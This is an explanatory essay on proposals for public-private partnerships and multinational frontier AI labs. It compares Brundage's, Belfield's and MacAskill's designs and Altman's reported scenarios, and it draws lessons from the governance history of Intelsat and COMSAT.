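# Public-private partnerships to build and share frontier AI: why companies would join, and who could capture them

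## What a shared frontier lab is, and who has proposed one

Private companies train the most capable AI systems. Those that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached are called frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete for customers, staff and chips. Several researchers, politicians and company heads have proposed that governments either build such systems with the companies or share what the companies build under common rules. A public-private partnership here means a venture in which governments and companies both contribute resources and divide the control, risks and returns by contract or treaty. A shared lab is a narrower arrangement in which one organisation, backed by several states and usually by companies too, trains advanced models for its members.

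No such lab is working at the frontier yet. The closest candidate, the European Future AI Initiative of December 2026, should start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

### What companies and states each bring

A state that wanted to train a frontier model by itself would first run short of engineers, because those who have done it before work for AI companies. It would also lack the companies' methods, which they keep secret from each other, and the weights of their models, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run or alter the model.

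The secrets differ between companies. After leaving OpenAI, Miles Brundage pointed out in his essay *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, written around the end of 2024, that one company's results fairly often surprise people at another. He took this as a sign that a joint project would know more than any one of its members.

Training and running a model also takes compute, meaning processors and time on them. Infobae, an Argentine news site, described OpenAI's Stargate programme as a plan for 10 gigawatts of capacity with $500 billion of associated investment. The European Union is planning seven large computing sites and mobilising about €30 billion for them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Both are plans and they cover different things, but the gap is so large that European governments seem unlikely to match the leading companies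 by spending alone.

States have other things to offer, and legal authority is the hardest to get elsewhere. Rival companies that pool research may break competition law, which has no exception for safety work. Brundage, who adds that he is no lawyer, suspected that governments would have to grant special permission. Only governments can make treaties or promise that nobody in their country will race ahead outside the agreement.

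Governments can also supply land, electricity and guards. When Brundage wrote, he believed that companies ran big, insecure AI datacentres and that governments ran secure ones, which he presumed were much smaller. He suggested a joint venture in which companies share electricity and physical protection from the state while each keeps its own chips. He also proposed that an agency such as the US National Security Agency regularly attack the defences to test them. And he thought governments could get security features into chips that single companies could not, because a company struggling to get processors from Nvidia is in no position to make demands.

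### Four arrangements under one name

People use the word "partnership" for at least four arrangements, and each asks something different of a company.

Joint building requires the most from companies, which put staff, methods and compute into one project and train a model that none of them owns alone. A company that joins therefore shares secrets it can't take back.

Joint buying of compute is a much smaller commitment. States or companies share the cost of processors and buildings, and each user then trains whatever models it likes. Europe's existing "AI factories" work roughly this way. They give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers without requiring them to build a common model.

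Sharing finished models affects who may use them but not how they are trained. Brundage sets out a range of options. A lab could let outsiders send a limited number of requests to its best model, offer a weaker version more freely, or place weaker models in secured datacentres abroad. It could also publish the weights for anyone to download, which gives the widest access but cannot be undone.

Finally, under oversight, the companies keep competing but an inspector supervises them. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement calling for mandatory testing before release and asking UN member states to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that 22 political leaders backed it. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and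 France were not among them, and the statement is not binding.

These arrangements can be combined, and a shared lab would normally involve both joint building and some sharing of the finished models. But they are easy to confuse. Infobae, for instance, described the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a self-regulatory body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up, as a reduced version of a merger of the leading labs. That seems wrong, because Infobae itself reports that the body is modelled on the private regulator that supervises American stockbrokers, who still compete with one another.

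### The CERN analogy and what it leaves open

The most common name for a shared lab is a "CERN for AI". CERN is the European physics research centre that runs the Large Hadron Collider. Many countries paid for its instruments and manage them together. The analogy appeals because CERN is civilian, international and open about its work, whereas the rival label, a "Manhattan Project for AI", suggests one nation, secrecy and weapons.

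It also shows that a group of states can keep a technology in one place and still share the decisions about it, which is the feature Brundage most wants to copy. He argues that the location of AI capability and the power over it are separate matters, and that a good design would concentrate the machines and people while sharing control. He favors concentration because he thinks a project far ahead of everyone else could slow down for safety work, while companies of similar strength can't do so without losing ground. He adds that people all over the world should share in the benefits of superhuman AI because they bear its risks.

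The analogy is less useful on money. CERN did not have to absorb companies that already owned the technology and were selling it. Brundage, comparing AI with nuclear energy, notes that AI began in private companies. A joint AI project therefore has to deal with existing owners from the start.

Brundage is frank that "CERN for AI" settles very little. He lists what his own definition leaves unspecified:

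- the goals of the project
- which countries belong, and how many
- what companies and countries get for joining
- its legal status (a government agency, say, or a non-profit that governments fund)
- how it takes big and small decisions
- whether it starts from scratch or builds on the existing industry
- how far it replaces other AI development, or runs alongside it
- in what order the steps come
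- who may sell the results, and on what terms

The list is a useful checklist because two proposals can share a name and differ on every item. Brundage thought the main obstacle was the lack of detail, because companies and governments had no plan that addressed feasibility and their own incentives.

In his own sketch, the members would begin with security, designing chips and datacentres from which nobody could steal the weights. They would then pool their safety research, let each company's experts attack the others' models, and agree on how much risk to accept. After that, they would combine compute and secret methods to push capability far beyond the human level, and then distribute versions of the result around the world. He puts capability late because otherwise thieves would get whatever the project had just achieved.

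He suggests that companies start with small matching steps. One company commits 1% of its compute, a rival does the same, the first company raises its commitment to 3%, and so on, so that no company takes a large risk at once. Promises could also bind only once enough parties have signed.

### Altman's three scenarios

A version of this idea came up at OpenAI in mid-October 2026, when chief executive Sam Altman told employees about three ways the development of advanced AI might end up under control. The Information first reported this on 19 October in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, citing unnamed sources. There were two, according to 龙's Chinese-language summary, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*. Other outlets retold the story, and their versions differ on some details.

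Altman appeared to favour an international inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that monitors the use of nuclear energy. He had already argued for such an agency in May 2023 with his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. Infobae writes as if Altman said in October that the agency would audit models before release and track compute worldwide. 龙 attributes both functions to the 2023 post, which is probably the safer reading.

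He also described what he called the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had suggested a CERN-like institution about ten years earlier. Under this plan, the leading labs would merge or work through one organisation, which would supply models to the participating countries.

In the remaining scenario, one company overpowers the rest. Altman called it the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A developer builds AI that can improve itself and becomes rich enough from it to cut every competitor off from computing power, which Altman described as melting "everyone else's GPUs" (the chips on which companies train models). He called this outcome terrible and said he mentioned it for completeness.

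Set against Brundage's checklist, the "Demis plan" is thin, at least as the press has relayed it:

| | Brundage's sketch | The "Demis plan" as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Superhuman AI for civilian use, built safely and then distributed | An end to the race between labs, and models for member countries |
| Members | The US early, with close allies and the states that make chips and chip equipment; China before long; in the end everyone | The leading labs and unnamed "participating" countries |
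| Incentives | For companies, safety from harsher regulation, revenue and prestige; for states, access and less to fear from rivals | Access to models for countries; nothing reported for companies |
| Legal status | Open | A merged lab, or one body above the labs |
| Decisions | Wider consent for higher stakes; some choices by people drawn at random | Not reported |
| New start or existing industry | Existing companies, which commit resources step by step | Existing companies |
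| Reach | Only the most capable systems | The leading labs |
| Order of steps | Security, safety, capability, distribution | Not reported |
| Sale of results | Open | Not reported |

The line on legal status covers two very different arrangements. In a merger, the owners of OpenAI or Anthropic would exchange their company for a stake in the merged organisation. If the labs only worked through a common organisation, each could keep its business and contribute some of its staff and compute. A company that would refuse a merger might accept this looser arrangement. The published accounts don't show which of the two Altman had in mind.

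The talk may be a poor guide to OpenAI's intentions. According to Inc. Russia, the company's leaders want to decide within a year what to support. Altman reportedly told staff that both the agency and the merger would need large-scale coordination, and that OpenAI must not lose ground to its rivals in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both preparing to go public, so any merger would have to satisfy many more shareholders.

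OpenAI's public position has since moved closer to oversight. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman credited competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. They also asked all frontier developers to accept shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to prove that safeguards are in place before each increase. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

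### Three positions and two kinds of capture

The people who want governments more closely involved fall into roughly three camps. One wants the United States to lead a joint project and pay the companies as partners. The researchers Haydn Belfield and William MacAskill have both proposed ventures along these lines. The second wants a lab without the United States or China, built by middle powers, which are states with substantial economic or technical strength that don't lead in AI. Its supporters worry about depending on those two countries. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in December 2026 that both had spent the past year restricting access to advanced technologies, as Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reported. The third would let the companies build the AI themselves but share things around it, such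 as access to the models, part of the ownership, and oversight. Hassabis has proposed a standards body for the oversight.

All of these arrangements are open to capture, in which one participant or group steers the joint body towards its own interests and away from the body's stated purpose. A leading company might help write rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or use public money and compute to extend its lead. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia make this complaint about the standards authority that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are founding. Both men have commercial reasons to dislike it, but they could still be right. Brundage also worries that a member with a secret AI project of its own could sabotage the joint project by using its votes to slow it down until the member had caught up.

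The government that hosts the lab, guards it and supplies its electricity could also turn the work towards its own military or diplomatic ends, or decide which other members get the best models. Brundage calls this capture by "the national security state" and warns that even the appearance of it would do damage. He has no clean solution, because protecting the weights from theft depends on close government involvement.

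## The case for a US-led project with companies as paid partners

Most of the leading AI companies are American, so anyone planning a joint project has to decide what role the US government should have. Haydn Belfield and William MacAskill would both let it lead, provided it brings in its allies and gives companies a way to earn money from the project. They differ on how much power the allies should have to block US decisions.

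### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, imagines a project in which the US government, allied governments and the leading Western AI companies build very large computing clusters and train frontier models on them. The goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The allies would be Britain, the EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The AI companies would include Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Belfield also wants three chip firms to take part: Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures them; and ASML in the Netherlands, which builds the machines TSMC uses.

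Belfield thinks CERN is a poor model. Its physics has little military use, so rival states can share it, whereas frontier AI is valuable to armies and spies. He would leave China out for that reason. He prefers the Joint Strike Fighter, the US-led programme that built the F-35 warplane. Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and firms from allied countries work as subcontractors. Allied governments pay in at one of three levels, which affects how much technology they receive, which subcontracts their firms can bid for, and their place in the queue for aircraft. Belfield admits the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

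The US government would make the decisions. Belfield considered unanimity, majority voting and weighted voting like the World Bank's, but thought each could end in deadlock or leave Washington on the losing side. Allies and companies would be informed and consulted instead of voting. Their power would come from the terms they negotiate before joining and from their freedom to leave. He thinks this would still restrain Washington, because members who felt ignored could withdraw their money and chips.

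The partnership would start with a pilot. Customers would already have ordered the current generation of chips, so the members would commit in advance to buying the next, build a cluster with it and train one frontier model. If that went well, they would repeat the process with each new generation, roughly every one or two years, so nobody would have to promise the full sum at the start. CERN grew in a similar way, one accelerator at a time.

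Belfield ranks this allied partnership against a purely private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race with rivals, and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security, behind the national project, and last on feasibility, where the private project ranks first because the companies already exist. The rankings are his own judgements, and he says he isn't trying to settle the debate.

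### How the companies would make money

Belfield wants companies in the project largely because the US government can't easily do without them. They hold most of the chips, staff and data. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would lead to years in court. The main law the government might use, the Defense Production Act, mostly requires companies to fill government orders first, which is far less power than the government would need to run an AI lab.

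Belfield also expects the companies to fight a purely state-run project, since it could shut them out of frontier AI. Much of their market value rests on the profits that investors expect from AI, and many of their executives hold their wealth in shares. He adds that technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and he doubts that any US government would risk a crash by taking their AI business away. He therefore wants an arrangement that lets them profit, which he thinks is the most likely way to get their willing help.

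He doesn't say how the revenue would be divided, but his design suggests where it would come from. Some companies would earn fees for building and running the clusters, as Lockheed Martin's subcontractors do for aircraft parts. Once the partnership had trained a model, it could also pass the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country, which would adapt the model and sell access to it. Alternatively, the partnership could run the model centrally and let users in member countries send requests to it, which would better protect the model from theft but leave the licensees less to sell.

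Companies would also be under some pressure to join. If the pilot succeeded, chip makers could sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps for a time only to the partnership. A company that wanted to stay at the frontier would then in practice have to join, although Belfield says that this would not ban private frontier training. An outside company could still train smaller models, build on the partnership's models, or buy older chips once the partnership had moved on. In Altman's worst scenario, one company cut its competitors off from computing power. Here a group of governments would do something similar by taking priority in chip orders. Belfield concedes that the number of frontier projects might fall from about four to one. Whether the terms would satisfy a company depends on what it could earn by staying outside.

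Belfield's argument about cost has held up less well. In 2024 he estimated that a leading cluster around 2030 would need 5 gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars, so a company building one would risk its own survival and have reason to want governments as investors. But OpenAI already plans twice that capacity for its Stargate programme, at a similar cost and with no treaty. The plan could fail, and Belfield expected that the very largest companies might manage to build such a cluster. Still, government money looks less attractive to companies now than it did when he wrote, and Washington's help with sites, permits and security is probably worth more to them.

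### What the allies could threaten

Belfield argues that the United States needs allies partly for their resources. Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean firms dominate the middle of the chip supply chain. Britain and Canada have researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of fairly cheap electricity.

These resources also give the allies bargaining power. If Washington shut them out, they could pool their resources in their own project. Belfield cites a report that the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, and that money could form the core of such a project. Even if the rival project never caught up, it would use chips and people that would then be unavailable to the US-only project, which would slow down while China's continued.

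He admits that the threat is not very strong. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence against China, and he doubts that Britain or France could replace it. He calls an allied project without Washington very much a second-best option and thinks it is mainly useful for getting better terms. The allies have reason to negotiate those terms early. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, but the Americans kept them out of decisions and denied them the weapon after the war.

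Von der Leyen's complaint about American restrictions on technology suggests that Washington doesn't yet feel this pressure.

### MacAskill's design

MacAskill goes into much more detail in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. He wanted a concrete plan to exist in case political opinion changed suddenly. He describes the note as a work in progress that he doesn't currently plan to take further, and he expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

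He defines AGI more strictly than most, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than any human, however expert. The plan is motivated by the worry that the first project to build it "could organically become a de facto world government", in the words of Forethought's summary of the series. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, this depends on how fast AI then improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how little the project needs from anyone outside it. Nobody knows how these will turn out, and the argument is only that the extreme case is possible.

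MacAskill therefore wants one project with a monopoly on building AGI, at least for a while, so that it can slow down or pause without a rival overtaking it. He also wants to prevent any single country from controlling the result. The project would have nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. Taiwan matters more to that supply chain than any of these four, but he leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later.

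Ownership would determine votes. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that follow the project's rules, including non-members, with half divided equally and half in proportion to population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other governments, companies and individuals, but only governments would get votes.

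A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. These decisions include which company gets the development contract, when to release a model, and what rules the model has to follow. The other founders would hold 15% of the votes, so the founders together would have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision without anyone else.

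One gap could matter a good deal. MacAskill's draft treaty, printed as an appendix, keeps the two-thirds of votes but drops the separate consent of the founders. It is also silent on what happens to the votes attached to shares that companies buy. Suppose companies bought the whole 23% and those votes lapsed. The United States would then have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could take even major decisions by itself. (Whether 52% would already amount to control by one state is a wider question than the voting rule.)

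### The training ban and the kill switches

To protect the monopoly, member countries would stop frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, a count of the calculations used in training. That is 50 times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Anyone training above the limit would need the project's approval and would have to let inspectors check that the new model wasn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. The project could change the limit as methods improved.

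Countries that stay outside but respect the limit would get a share of the profits, cheap access to some models, permission to trade in AI products, and a promise that members won't use AI against their sovereignty. Members would cut off all AI-related trade with outside countries that don't respect the limit.

MacAskill's most unusual proposals are meant, he says, to stop the United States from seizing the project's datacentres once AGI exists. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the datacentres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

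These safeguards would help, but a kill switch that stops a datacentre doesn't stop a copy of the model that someone has already made. The weights have to be in usable form wherever the model runs, and half of those places would be on American soil.

### What would happen to the companies

Under this plan, the international organisation would own the models and hire one or more companies to develop them. MacAskill mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates. To attract them, the organisation would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than a company could otherwise expect. Companies could also buy shares and receive profits in proportion. The draft treaty reserves actual membership for companies worth more than $1 trillion.

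MacAskill's plan would be a much bigger change for a frontier developer than Belfield's partnership. Belfield's companies would take part in a venture and could sell access to what it makes. In MacAskill's plan, the company that won the contract would work for a client that owns the intellectual property, and a company could gain the right to sell the results only if the members approved it as a major decision. A developer that lost the contract would still face the training limit. MacAskill seems to regard the larger training runs as the main incentive, which may well appeal more to researchers than to shareholders.

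He admits to serious doubts about whether the plan is better than well-regulated private development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out in detail. The governance would be very unusual, officials might make worse decisions than companies, and centralising the work could itself concentrate power.

### Why Washington might agree

MacAskill thinks the United States has reason to accept the plan because it would entrench the US lead. The United States would own most of a monopoly while others shared the cost. Foreign researchers might be more willing to help if their own countries had a stake. The best American researchers might be too, since some would hesitate to work for a project owned by their government alone. The allies could also promise the project priority access to new chips, while TSMC and ASML expanded production.

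He also lists threats the allies could make. They could refuse to supply chips or chip-making machines, or offer them to China. They could bar their citizens from American AI projects, close their markets to American AI, or start an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European planemaker that took on Boeing. The most extreme threats he lists are cyberattacks, strikes on datacentres and war.

Most of these sound far-fetched at present, as MacAskill acknowledges. He thinks they would become more plausible if governments expected AI to start improving itself very quickly, because countries outside the winning project would then fear losing all their power. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable in scale to electricity or the internet. In that case, sharing the cost would be a more important reason to cooperate, and the plan would be less likely to happen. This weakens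 his argument, because the companies seem to be solving the cost problem by themselves.

### Intelsat and the company that Congress created

MacAskill calls the organisation he proposes "Intelsat for AGI". Intelsat was the international body that built and ran the first global system of communications satellites, and he and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They chose it as a model over CERN, which was for science, and the Manhattan Project, which was for war, because satellites, like AI, were mainly a business with strategic importance.

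AT&T carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, and in 1960 it told the regulator that it planned its own satellite network. The network would have concentrated on rich countries, where the traffic was. The Kennedy administration wanted to reach developing countries too, because that would be a success in the Cold War, and it disliked the idea of an AT&T monopoly.

American officials disagreed about who should own the system. The Defense Department favoured private owners because it thought they would be quicker. The State Department preferred public ownership, which would look better abroad. In 1962 Congress settled on a compromise, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), which began work as a privately owned corporation on 1 February 1963, according to COMSAT (1978). Telecommunications carriers took half its shares and the general public took the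 other half. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia then made an interim agreement in August 1964. Governments signed the treaty, and each could name a public or private body to invest on its behalf. A US Senate report from the time of Intelsat's privatisation describes these bodies, the "signatories", as the system's real owners and operators. Most were state postal and telephone services. The American signatory, COMSAT, also managed the whole system and hired manufacturers to build the satellites.

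The contract terms appear in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), which reprints the treaty. COMSAT needed the members' approval for any contract above $500,000. When bids were equally good, it tried to spread the work among members in proportion to their investment. Contractors had to give every member royalty-free use of inventions made with Intelsat's money, but they could normally ask for payment on fair terms for inventions they had brought with them. Rockets were exempt from the free sharing, presumably because the same technology can launch nuclear missiles.

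### One vote, worked through

Each member's quota set its share of the cost and its number of votes. The negotiators estimated each country's likely use from its international telephone traffic. They also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised America's estimate. They expected the system to cost $200 million. The table applies the rule to the quotas in the treaty's annex. The last column shows the quotas that would have remained if countries that joined later had taken the full 17% open to them.

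| Member | Quota = votes, 1964 | Part of the $200 million | Votes after full dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (COMSAT) | 61.0 | $122.0m | 50.6 |
| Britain | 8.4 | $16.8m | 7.0 |
| France | 6.1 | $12.2m | 5.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | $12.2m | 5.1 |
| Canada | 3.75 | $7.5m | 3.1 |
| Australia | 2.75 | $5.5m | 2.3 |
| Japan | 2.0 | $4.0m | 1.7 |
| Twelve others | 9.9 | $19.8m | 8.2 |
| Later members | none | none | 17.0 |

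Approving a large satellite contract was one of fourteen matters that required more than a simple majority. Unless the members agreed unanimously, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own vote by at least 12.5. The United States had 61.0 votes, so a contract needed 73.5. All the other members together had only 39, so nothing could pass without the United States. But the United States couldn't pass a contract alone, or even with Britain, because together they had only 69.4 votes. Adding France brought the total to 75.5, which was enough.

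If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra votes required for such a contract fell from 12.5 to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5. The Europeans could therefore delay a contract but could not block it permanently if those three countries voted with the United States. Britain's 8.4 votes were a tenth of a vote too few to meet the requirement alone.

The limit on later members protected the American majority. New members' quotas came out of everyone else's in proportion, so the American quota could fall no lower than 83% of its original 61.0%, or 50.6%. Hadshar and MacAskill's report for Forethought gives the original quota as 60.1%, which evidently transposes two digits of the treaty's figure, because 83% of 60.1% is 49.9%, short of the majority they say the rule guaranteed. Most decisions turned out to be unanimous anyway.

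### How the American share fell

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. A permanent agreement was to follow, and everyone expected Europe to have better technology, and so more bargaining power, by the time the two sides negotiated it. The Americans wanted speed and control over the early choices, above all the type of satellite, and they got both. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the system covered the globe in 1969.

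The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), came into force in 1973. From then on, each member's investment depended on how much it used the satellites, so the American share would shrink as other countries made more calls. No member of the governing board could cast more than 40% of the votes, whatever its investment, and any excess went in equal parts to the rest of the board. An important decision could pass with the support of either at least four board members holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three board members, however many votes those three held. The second option meant that the United States could no longer block a decision that nearly every other board member supported.

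COMSAT had given up managing the Intelsat system by 1979. In 1996 it was still Intelsat's largest investor, but with a share of only 19%, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

By then Intelsat was also losing customers. National satellite systems had appeared in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and undersea fibre-optic cables took over much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. The end of the Cold War removed Washington's political reason for supporting Intelsat. In 2000 Congress passed a law calling for full privatisation (GAO, *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act*, 2004), and private shareholders took over in July 2001.

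### Where satellites and AI differ

Intelsat shows that a government can lead a commercial venture, let private firms earn money from it and still accept limits on its own vote. The American majority was also temporary. But AI lacks several of the conditions that made this possible.

The US government controlled the only rockets that a Western company could use to launch a communications satellite, and from 1965 a presidential directive prohibited such launches from the United States outside Intelsat. AT&T could design its own satellites, but it needed the government to launch them. In AI, companies own almost all of the chips, employ most of the experts and already sell the product. The closest equivalent to the rockets is the supply of new chips, so it makes sense that Belfield and MacAskill both rely on it. However, it would give the government less control than the rockets did, because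 companies keep the chips they have already bought.

COMSAT was also a new company, so it had no existing business to defend, and Congress could write its purpose and the make-up of its board into law before it had any shareholders. The nearest counterpart to OpenAI or Google was AT&T, and the US government set up COMSAT partly to keep AT&T from owning the system.

The biggest difference is that an AI model is easier to copy than a satellite network. Intelsat's members could use its inventions for years without having a rival network, because building one took factories and rockets. Europe's first communications satellite went up on an American rocket in 1974, and its own Ariane rocket was not ready until 1979. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only chips to run it.

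It was also fairly easy to see what Intelsat's members were doing, because satellites are visible in orbit and each country needed approval for the ground stations that connected to them. Training a model is harder to see because it happens inside a building. Belfield hopes that a joint project would be easier to watch than a secret national one, because the members would have to tell each other when a training run started, how long it would last and how much compute it would use. They could then share some of that information with China to reassure it. This wouldn't show the members what outsiders were doing, so for that he relies on tracking chips and inspecting datacentres.

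The promise to renegotiate later may be worth less too. Europe could wait because its bargaining position was improving. MacAskill's draft allows the interim terms to last until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI gives its owner as much power as he fears, the allies would be negotiating when they had the least to offer. The report on Intelsat for Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its lead to grow.

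In one respect the allies are better placed than they were in 1964, because Washington now needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, at least until it has enough chips or can make them at home. Hadshar and MacAskill expect this to help the allies get better terms but also to slow the talks. In 1964, Europeans considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but gave up the idea because they lacked the technology, and Washington invited them in for its own reasons. Intelsat is therefore poor evidence that allied threats would work, since nobody made any.

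### Would the secrets leak?

A project with more governments and more staff gives spies more targets. Americans point to Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Belfield calls him perhaps the most important of the atomic spies. MacAskill lists security among the drawbacks of his own plan compared with a US-only project.

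Belfield replies that several of the other atomic spies were Americans, so excluding foreigners would not have protected the secrets. The United States also already shares highly sensitive intelligence with its closest allies, which have satisfied it that they can protect the material. He would put the clusters on American soil and have American security agencies guard the buildings, computers and staff. He also thinks the companies are a worse risk. In 2024, none of them had reached level three on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND, at which a lab could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Protection against a determined foreign state starts at level four.

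MacAskill would keep the founding group small and divide the encrypted weights. Outside countries that respected the training limit would share in the profits and could use the models, so they would have less reason to steal the weights.

The answer is fairly convincing when the partnership is compared with private companies, because a guarded joint project would probably leak less than today's labs. It is less convincing when the alternative is a US-only project, which Belfield himself ranks above the partnership. Belfield's and MacAskill's remedies also conflict. Belfield would secure the project by putting everything in one country under one government's guard, which leaves the allies with little physical control. MacAskill would give them that control by spreading datacentres across several countries, but each extra site is another place to break into.

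Selling the model also creates a risk of theft. Belfield compares transferring weights to licensed companies with shipping enriched uranium to power stations under international inspection. But a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, so inspectors can't detect the theft by checking for missing stock, as they can with uranium. Encryption doesn't protect training methods, because researchers carry those in their heads.

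That leaves strict rules for staff. Belfield says employees might need government vetting of their finances and private lives, and permission to travel to conferences. Some would work in sealed, windowless rooms without their phones. Some jobs might be open only to citizens, a restriction American employers can't normally impose unless the government requires it. He expects these rules to slow research and make hiring harder, and he doubts that any company would accept them unless its competitors had to do the same.

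## The case for a lab built without the United States and China

Belfield saw an allied AI project without the United States mainly as a threat that could win the allies better terms. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) presents it as the best choice these countries have. The memo, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has 29 authors, including the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It calls middle powers "AI bridge powers" and argues that none of them could stay at the frontier alone.

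### Dependency or weakness

A country that buys access to American or Chinese models gives its supplier some power over it. The supplier or its government could copy sensitive data, degrade the service, keep the best version at home or raise the price. The developer's choices about a model's answers and refusals also carry over into every product that uses the model. But if the country limits its use of foreign AI to avoid these risks, its companies and armed forces may fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues call the first danger "dependency" and the second "weakness". They worry most about governments, because citizens can't switch to a different tax office the way a company can switch suppliers.

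Their evidence is mostly analogy. They expect governments to restrict exports of frontier AI for security reasons, as governments did with nuclear technology and cryptography. Von der Leyen's complaint about American and Chinese restrictions suggests that the worry is reasonable, although restricting some technologies is much less severe than cutting off an ally's AI.

A joint lab would still depend on American-made processors. According to the plan's notes, these would in practice supply the lab's computing power, and the plan assumes continued access to them. Washington could therefore stop the lab from growing, but it couldn't so easily stop the lab from using chips it already had. Members would still be better off than a customer who rents a model and can lose access to it overnight.

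The memo compares four ways for a country to get frontier AI. It adapts the comparison from *An Airbus for AI*, a 2025 brief by the Public AI Network, and adds a multinational partnership as an option.

| Option | How close to the frontier | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed models | Several months behind | The provider can restrict or end the service | Low at first, then continuing dependence |
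| Use models whose weights are public | Further behind, and perhaps falling back | Less dependence, but some remains | Low |
| Support a national AI company | Behind, because efforts are scattered | Partial, and foreign investors may own much of it | High for each country |
| Build a model together | At the frontier, if members pool enough | Shared among the members | High in total, but divided |

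The partnership is rated best on every criterion except cost, where it is rated affordable. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the other options already exist and have visible faults, while the partnership is only a plan and is rated on what it would achieve if it worked.

Models with public weights look like the strongest alternative to such a lab, because nobody can take back a copy that a government has downloaded. The paper gives several reasons not to rely on them. Some licences restrict use; Meta's Llama licence, for instance, prohibits most military applications. As public models become more dangerous, security agencies will probably press developers to stop releasing them. Staying behind the frontier also does growing economic harm, because the leaders earn money for their next model while the follower's whole economy works with weaker tools.

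The memo is less clear about how far behind public models are. Its comparison puts the lag at more than six months, but elsewhere it mentions only three months for certain capabilities. The case for a new lab is much stronger if developers stop publishing their weights.

### Why the states would pay together

The economic argument for pooling is that the cost of training a model doesn't rise with the number of people who use it, so ten countries can share one model for about the same training bill as one country would pay alone. The cost of running the model does rise with use.

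Abecassis and colleagues start from an estimate that the most expensive training run of 2025 cost $480 million, including hardware and electricity but not researchers' salaries. They multiply this by 2.4 each year, the average annual growth between 2016 and 2024, which gives $1.15 billion for 2026, about $2.8 billion for 2027 and $6.6 billion for 2028. The cost of the leading computing cluster would rise from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion by 2028.

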